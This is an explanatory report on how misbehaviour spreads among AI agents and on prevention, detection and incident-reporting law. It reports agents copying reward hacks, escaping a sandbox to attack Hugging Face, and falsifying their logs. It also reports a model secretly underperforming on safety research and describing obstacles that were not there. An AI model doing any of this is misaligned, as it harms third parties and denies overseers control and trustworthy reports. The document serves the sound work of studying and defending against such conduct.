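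Controls reduce spread only if they are switched on, and low adoption may be a bigger obstacle than weak controls. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded spread over as many as five successive agents. They found that isolation already built into the software stopped it completely, but none of the deployments they observed had switched on the critical controls.

### Cheating that passes between agents

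*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that agents can pick up reward hacking from one another during ordinary work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with each piece labeled as accepted or rejected.

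| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw the cheat then cheated themselves. One likely reason is that agents could also see in the record how to pass an impossible test. Vaid suggests that future research test whether removing rejected work from the record stops the spread.

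In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it. Deleting the sentence would have been an easy preventive control, but someone would have had to know that it mattered.

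Warnings from honest agents helped much more when the cheat had not been marked as accepted. When the record showed a cheat without a label, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned against it in the team chat. When the record marked the same cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach the team before the system accepts the work, and that the system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests. The result supports early action, but indirectly. The experiment changed the label rather than when the warning arrived, so it measures the effect of approval more than the effect of delay.

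One result favours remedy, because replacing agents that had picked up a habit of cheating removed most of it. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

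Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, 64 always submitted honest work, and the other 191 were free to choose. On one problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% by that later round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

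The rise to 30% shouldn't be used to calculate R, because most of the early cheating must have started somewhere other than the planted cheater. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated early on, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. A separate experiment suggests one other source, since seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated.

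Some models were also much more likely than others to copy cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts in which it could see an accepted cheat. But other researchers found an earlier Claude model more likely than a GPT model to copy cheats, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test and supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments.

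### Estimates of R for AI agents

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, explain how a large group of agents could go wrong even if each agent rarely does. One agent misbehaves by accident, others adopt what it is doing, and the group fails if this happens faster than agents recover or people stop them. In the simplest version of their model,

R = contacts per hour × hours before the agent recovers or is stopped × chance that a contact adopts the behaviour

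This R already includes the effect of the response, so a faster response lowers it. Suppose each affected agent hands work to one other agent an hour, and 40% of recipients adopt the behaviour. If each affected agent runs for five hours, R is 2 and the problem grows, but stopping each one after two hours lowers R to 0.8, and the problem dies out.

Acting faster still helps once R is below 1. Each starting case then leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases in total, including itself, which is five when R is 0.8 and two when R is 0.5. Starting cases are hard to rule out. If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, a company that runs 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one. Making individual agents safer reduces that chance but doesn't determine how far the problem spreads afterwards.

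Wu and colleagues tested the adoption step in 20 scenarios. Agents from four model services took a forbidden action in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks where they took over work already heading towards it. They were also more likely to take the action after such a handover than when asked for it directly. Each figure is based on one attempt per scenario, and the unsafe work came from an artificially weakened model. Wu and colleagues warn against multiplying these rates by a number of contacts to get R, because they observed only single handovers and no chain of spread.

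*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports values of R from 12 simulated runs with 30 personal assistants each. Every assistant in a run used the same model. The R values in the table are measurements for assistants affected early in a run, and the other columns are calculated from those values using the two formulas. The 85% efficacy is an assumption.

| Model | Early R | Limit on θ for isolation alone | Coverage needed from an 85% effective vaccine |
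|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 76% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 64% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 63% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 47% | 62% |

These values are lower than the R of many human diseases, so either prevention or remedy could work even if it were far from perfect. But each value is based on only 19 to 30 early cases, and one assistant that affected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi. The assistants also acted only when their users gave them a task, so the speed of spread depended largely on the users' schedules. Agents that contact each other directly could have the same R with much less time between cases.

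Growth in these runs was roughly linear, at about one new case every two time steps, because assistants rarely came across an affected document. If growth is linear, a delay of 20 steps adds about ten cases whether it comes early or late, and the doubling formula overstates how many cases a long delay adds. However, a group of 30 is too small to settle whether growth is linear or exponential. Each run began with three cases, which can double only three times before they have affected 24 of the 30 assistants. Exponential growth could continue for much longer in a group of 30,000.

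The runs also qualify Vaid's result about fresh agents, because clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak if the affected documents remain in circulation. One document kept causing new cases for 41 steps. Responders have to clean up what agents have written as well as the agents.

### Agents do not mix evenly

The simplest epidemic formulas assume that any two members of a population are equally likely to meet. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists several ways in which real groups of agents break the assumptions behind R. The agents share back-end systems and passwords, their connections change, and defenders adapt. The paper therefore offers its calculations as illustrations, not predictions. An R of 2.5 or 21 for agents is also only an illustration, since both values come from thinking about human disease.

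In the 30-assistant runs, 53% of the affected assistants affected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading, and it makes prevention much more effective when it targets the biggest spreaders. The average early R (the number of assistants each affected assistant goes on to affect) was 1.66 across the four models. Perfectly protecting a random 20% of assistants would lower it to about 1.3, so the problem would still grow. If the same protection had gone to the 20% that did the most spreading, R would have fallen to about 0.5.

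That second figure is a best case, because it assumes that someone knows the superspreaders in advance. Thompson and colleagues note that superspreaders are hard to identify among people. A company may find it easier to identify them among its agents, since it can count how many agents read each shared file. But the spread was less concentrated among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, none of which affected more than three others.

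Responders can also have less time when some agents have more contact than others. If the agent whose output is most widely read is among the first cases, the problem may reach much of the organisation before anyone has finished investigating. On balance, uneven contact favours prevention, particularly controls on the few files and agents that everyone relies on. It also helps remedy when responders can trace several cases to one source.

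### Identical models fail together

Agents that run the same model may make the same mistake without any contact, and banning messages between them would not prevent that. Such mistakes are often hard to tell apart from ones that spread from agent to agent. For example, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to share ways to cheat, but they may already have been inclined to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

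Shared faults change the timing of harm even if they do not change the average amount. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure each year. If their faults are independent, about ten firms fail each year and the others can learn from them. If all the firms depend on one model with one shared fault, no firm fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other year. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but in the second no firm fails early enough for the others to learn from it.

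Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated something similar in a stock market. They measured how three language models responded to news about a stock they held, then had hundreds of simulated traders respond the same way. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. All the agents sold everything within one decision cycle, so there was no spread from one agent to the next that anyone could interrupt.

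The simulated market already had a triggered control, the pause that American exchanges apply when a large stock's price moves too far, but it never started in the 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other controls prevented the crashes. One froze orders automatically without waiting for a language model to respond, and the other enforced hard loss limits outside the model. Both had to be in place before the headline appeared. Shared weaknesses are therefore a strong reason to prefer prevention and automatic triggers to any response that requires people to notice a problem and discuss it.

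Using several different models may also offer protection. If half of the agents an affected agent meets run a model that resists the problem, R falls by half, just as it would with a perfect vaccine at 50% coverage. But models from different developers can share a weakness. Wang and Saxena tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold their whole position after the same fake headline.

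### One update can reach every copy

The strongest argument for remedy is that software is much easier to treat than people. A health service has to vaccinate people one at a time, which takes months. When thousands of firms use a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can update it for all of them at once, and the update can treat affected agents as well as protect the others. Because the update reaches every firm, a fix that works 60% of the time is enough to stop spread at an R of 2.5, although it would have to work more than 95% of the time at an R of 21.

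When many agents depend on one model, a fault in that model can appear in all of them, but a central update can also repair them all. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly the fault does damage. If a harmful behavior spreads between agents over several weeks, an update may arrive early enough to prevent most of the harm, but in the simulated market it would have come after the crash.

An update also doesn't reach copies of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves, and it doesn't clean the files that affected agents have already written. A hurried update is risky too, because any mistake in it spreads to every copy that receives it. A developer can limit that risk by sending the update to a few customers first, but this slows the rollout.

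Even a perfect update does nothing about the time before anyone notices the fault.

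## Whether warning signs are seen and acted on in time

People can notice a fault early and still not stop it. In the best-documented example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack, the first more than six weeks earlier.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to see the most its models could do, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could download software packages through a shared internal service. They discovered they could also leave notes there for other agents, and over time the notes became a message board.

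Many agents had a reason to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. Agents with an impossible task and plenty of time often tried to cheat.

### The dates and the decisions

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in the shared service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Agents were still using the board in June.

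On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service on June 26, but responders discovered this only on July 5, after heavy agent traffic crashed it. This time OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement with the known weaknesses blocked.

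Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the replacement had come online, and set up a new message board that afternoon. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Early on July 11, agents used what they had found to make Hugging Face's production systems release internal data. By July 13, they had run their own code on 41 of the company's server processes and copied four private collections of source code.

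Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the package service. OpenAI staff linked the agents to the breach on July 20, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials the staff had found among the agents' files. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

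The table assigns the main intervals to the steps of the response delay. Some intervals overlap.

| From | To | Length | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note, May 12 | A team sees the board, about May 26 | 14 days | Noticing the sign |
| A team sees the board | Service taken offline, July 5 | 40 days | Recognising trouble and deciding to act |
| Alert traced to the test, June 27 | Service taken offline | 8 days | Deciding to act |
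| Internet access regained, July 8 | Next alert, July 19 | 11 days | Noticing the sign |
| Alert, July 19 | Link to Hugging Face found, July 20 | 1 day | Tracing the cause |
| Link found | All use of the main model stopped, July 25 | 5 days | Putting the control fully in force |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 | California's lawsuit, November 16 | 118 days | Legal response |

OpenAI could have shut the agents' route to the internet 46 days before the breach, when its staff first saw it. A stop on June 27 would have come 14 days before the breach, and a longer halt after July 5 would have come six days before it. The response that began on July 19 came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It was also not quite fast enough to protect OpenAI itself, as agents read 956 secrets in the company's cloud storage and created another administrator account in the five hours after that day's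 alert.

The weeks of delay probably worsened the problem as well as prolonging it. While the first message board was in use, OpenAI trained the internal research model that was later responsible for most of the attack. In rare cases during training, agents improvised ways to communicate and earned rewards for work that relied on them. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents did not communicate without permission more often as training went on, but they shared far more significant information when they did. Closing the board in May might therefore have corrected this behavior in the model as well as fixing the network vulnerability.

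### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack.

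More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. They believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for files that would show how the grader worked so that they could get around it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

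The attack lost momentum on July 12 because many of the agents' runs ended and the stolen data had not helped them cheat. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. A run with a larger time budget might have continued longer.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents altered the record of what they had done, so that at least one logged command was not the command that had run. This is the most important finding for future warnings. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seem to have been trying to deceive the automated grader rather than people. The steps they took to set up the deception also remained visible. Still, a log is much less useful for warnings if the agent can edit it, so an organisation should record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach.

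The investigation had substantial limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They couldn't run the main model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could ask for more data and sometimes received it. There was so much material that they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

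OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's terms. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

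The independent report's most important limitation on the question of warning signs is that OpenAI restricted its scope. The agreed period began on June 26, a month after the first sighting, and nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later. The report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI had investigated or what it planned to change. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of what staff knew in May and June, and what they decided, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

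### Foresight, detection or escalation

OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. The agents also used previously unreported weaknesses in the package service. Other facts make the failure to foresee the attack harder to excuse.

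But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and had studied cheating by AI models for a decade. It also didn't need to predict the exact weakness. A designer who assumed only that some agent would eventually break into the package service could have cut the service off from the internet. OpenAI is now building its research systems on that assumption, with several independent barriers, so that compromising one service doesn't give access to the rest.

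Detection worked better than one might expect before the attack but badly during it. Staff or monitoring tools picked up warning signs in May, on June 27 and on July 5. After agents regained internet access on July 8, more than 11 days passed before an alert led anyone to the attack. By then Hugging Face had found the breach, repaired what it could and told the public.

Escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority and knowledge to act on it, seems to have been the weakest step before the breach. The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or why it mattered, when they approved repairs on July 5 and 6. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a compromised server. If they had known that agents in separate sandboxes were sharing what they learned, they would have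 had a much stronger reason to keep the evaluations off while they looked for other routes.

This is easier to see afterwards. Network scanning is roughly what people expect from agents in a hacking test, and if on-call staff stopped every test that looked like hacking, they would soon have stopped them all. The June 27 decision was a mistake mainly because the agents had left the area they were supposed to hack in. The responders had found evidence of that, but the default was to let the run continue unless somebody had a good enough reason to stop it.

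OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most serious alerts. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This triggered control is sensible because engineers no longer have to prove that something is dangerous. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time for an hour-long response.

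The new rule will work only if false alarms are fairly rare. Reviewing 20 serious alerts a day, at half an hour each, would take ten hours, and staff would be under pressure to call an alert false so research could resume. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

### Safeguards that OpenAI used in its products

OpenAI also claims that three safeguards in its commercial products, with different functions, would have flagged the activity.

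The first is a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. It would have classified the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe, but this is weak evidence that it would have helped, because hacking was the assigned task and the filter would presumably have flagged honest attempts too. OpenAI had switched it off so that the test could run.

The second is the set of instructions and software that surrounds a model in OpenAI's coding product. In early experiments after the incident, this inexpensive safeguard cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. It might still not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and a single agent's note was enough to start a message board. If 1 agent in 100 would otherwise have tried to break out, the safeguard would lower this to 1 in 10,000, and a test with 20,000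 agents would still produce about two that tried.

The third safeguard looks the most relevant. A second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the agent can take it, then either blocks the action or asks the user. When OpenAI tested this on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. This was OpenAI's own preliminary work, on an attack it already understood. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped. But even a mediocre reviewer would have had thousands of chances to catch something.

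If OpenAI is right about these safeguards, it failed partly because it didn't apply them widely enough. It used them in products for customers but ran its most persistent research model without them. The company says it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research experiments like these. The model reached the public's systems even though the public couldn't use it, so developers may feel safer than they should when they remove protections from internal models.

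### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

Governments began to respond about a month after OpenAI's disclosure. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month. It served its own subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on November 16.

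The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their protections, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and too little supervision. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. No court has ruled on these allegations.

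Whether the claim is convincing depends on the date considered. In April, before anyone had seen a message board, OpenAI could have foreseen that some agent would cheat, but few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. By July 7, when OpenAI restarted the evaluations, it had evidence that agents were communicating, had reached the internet and had taken over an internal server. An attack on an outside company was then much easier to foresee. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

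California adds that the attack was not an isolated case. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, the company had disclosed 27 incidents, which leaves more than 50 unknown to the public. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and would not describe all the incidents.

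In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. The company points to its technical report, the independent report, the organisations it notified, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing incidents. It also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

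The first part of the reply is somewhat persuasive. Few companies would publish an hour-by-hour account of their own failure, and much of the case against OpenAI relies on that account. The second part may show that the lawsuit is unfair, but it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because a danger that every laboratory has already found is easier to foresee.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying the state wants "innovation that follows the law". The state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by one defendant, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations quite differently, but an order to change how the company tests its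 models would probably matter more than the fine.

### Warnings that developers find late or miss

Reports under OpenAI's new framework show that some incidents are discovered late. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports, which appeared on September 17. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers four more from October, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months afterwards. When a company searches old records with better tools, it finds problems that its monitors missed at the time. A rising count of incidents may therefore mean that agents are behaving worse or that people are looking harder.

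The difference between METR's earlier count of 44 incidents and the 80 that California cites does not establish a trend, because the counts come from different sources and may define an incident differently.

The Hugging Face agents at least did things that a monitor could look for. An agent that quietly does its job badly is harder to detect. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, compared how the company's GPT-6 Astra model did on matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when told it was safety research. It didn't tell anyone that it was holding back. Staff had already seen it drop working solutions and describe obstacles that weren't there, but the company's monitors mostly failed to notice.

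One reason may be that bad work looks much like an honest failure. A model that completes 16% of the items fails at most of them, so no single failure is suspicious. By a standard statistical calculation, a team would need about 490 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 16% and 10%. Few teams would collect that many matched examples unless they already suspected a problem.

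The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks were uncomfortable, such as teaching another model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing them would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also have been a useful warning, because somebody would have read it and decided what to do. When a model hides its objection, the researchers may instead conclude that a safety method doesn't work.

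This makes it riskier to rely on AI for the checking, as Wijk and colleagues had to. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI found almost no gap with that model. But OpenAI's comparison involved coding tasks, which differ from reading transcripts of other agents' misconduct.

### What developers have to report, and by when

If companies recognise warnings late or keep them to themselves, governments can require them to report what they find. California and the European Union have such rules for developers of the most advanced models.

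California's rule is in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 law usually called SB 53. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

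- somebody gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

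The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no fixed number of days for these developers to report, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines.

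| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

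In California, the reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Under the EU code, it begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. So if OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, the period would have begun around July 20, with deadlines of July 25 under the code and August 4 in California. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on July 21, before either deadline, so neither rule would have made its response faster.

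An earlier report could have helped, but only if the law had covered the early signs. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to each of them, a report on the May 26 sighting would have been due by June 10, a month before the breach. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems, and one on the July 5 discovery would have been due on July 20. When a problem moves this quickly, a 15-day deadline is useful mainly to the next company that faces it.

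The law also probably covered none of those signs. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's fourth category comes closest, since agents tried to falsify their records. However, the company's lawyer could argue that the agents meant to fool a grading program, and that using a message board broke the rules but was not deception. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

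California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These summaries might reveal risks of this kind sooner, since they could mention an unusually persistent model or a weak sandbox. But 60 days passed between the first note on the message board and an attack on another company, which is less than the interval between two summaries.

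Other companies may learn little from the reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Confidentiality protects security details and makes companies more willing to be frank, but a developer whose agents share a similar package service might not hear about a message board in time to check for one.

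The software industry has a faster route for warnings about software weaknesses. On July 6, a day after finding that agents had taken over its package service, OpenAI told the service's maker, JFrog, about the weakness the agents had used, which allowed JFrog to repair it for other customers. Such a patch protects people who have never heard of the incident, but they don't learn from it that agents had begun to work together. Two days later, the agents were back on the internet through a different weakness in the same software.

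## How long law takes, and whether it comes before or after disaster

California and the EU adopted their incident-reporting duties before AI had caused a catastrophe, contrary to the common claim that safety law always follows disaster. The claim does have historical support, and American drug law provides two of the best examples.

### Two drug laws that followed disasters

In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a flavoured liquid called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. Published animal experiments had already pointed to the danger, but Massengill checked only how the liquid tasted and looked, and no law required it to test whether the product was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The US Food and Drug Administration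 (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

President Roosevelt signed a new drug law on June 25, 1938, about eight months after doctors reported the first deaths. It required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress could act this quickly because Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a wider reform of food and drug law in 1933, and legislators had been arguing over it since. After the deaths, they added the safety requirement to a bill that was otherwise largely written.

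Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide before its maker withdrew it there in November 1961. An American company had applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell it, but Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and used her authority under the 1938 law to keep asking for more. Some American women received the drug in trials, and about 17 affected children were born in the United States.

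In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and already had a bill before Congress. President Kennedy signed a version of it that October, less than three months after the article. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked, and they could no longer start selling one simply because the FDA had failed to object in time.

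The 1938 law came after one disaster and before another. It was too late to protect Massengill's customers, but it was in force more than 20 years before Americans who were pregnant in 1961 needed it. The 1962 law shows that a disaster can get a law passed without determining what the law contains. Thalidomide's main fault was that it was dangerous, but the law's main new requirement was proof that drugs work, because that was in the bill Kefauver had ready.

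### Two sets of rules that came earlier

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that containment should match the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

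Nobody knew of any accident, so the evidence was reasoning about what might happen. The NIH could act without a new statute because it paid for much of the research and could withhold its grants. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none of them. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared. Critics think the original rules delayed useful research without any benefit, while supporters see them as a precaution that scientists kept only as long as they needed it.

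This is an encouraging case for early action, but private investors and customers pay for the most advanced AI models, so no public body can stop the work by withholding grants. A few AI companies could agree to a pause, as the biologists did, but they have far more money at stake.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, was partly preventive and partly remedial. In June 1974, chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985, governments agreed on a framework treaty that promised cooperation but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had published the measurements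 that firmly tied the loss to CFCs.

The damage to the ozone layer was therefore visible by then, but the feared wave of skin cancers was not. The first version of the Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which was too little. However, it also required regular scientific reviews and let governments tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty, so they could start early and correct the rules later. Within three years they had agreed to a full phase-out.

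| Rules | Evidence at the time | What was ready | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | More than 100 deaths | A bill from 1933 | 8 months from the first reported deaths |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thousands of injured children, mostly abroad | A bill from 1961 | 10 months from the German withdrawal |
| Recombinant-DNA guidelines, 1976 | Reasoning, with no known accident | A funder that could withhold grants | 23 months from the public letter |
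| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone loss, before its cause was firmly established | A framework treaty from 1985 | 13 years from the first warning, 28 months from the report of ozone loss |

Four famous cases can't show how often law comes before disaster, but they are enough to refute the claim that it always comes after. They also suggest that preparation makes lawmaking much faster, since in each case somebody had a bill, a treaty or the power to withhold money before the decisive moment.

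### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected many more cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume has 14 case studies, most of them about warnings that governments ignored for decades. In Britain, for instance, the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 on the harm from asbestos dust, but the government didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. As with tobacco, the delay lasted long after there was good evidence of harm.

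A sceptic can object that the agency chose cases in which the warning turned out to be right. If most warnings are wrong, a government that acted on them all would ban many harmless things. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms, and judged that only four were. The rest included real dangers, risks that scientists still dispute, and alarms that never led to regulation.

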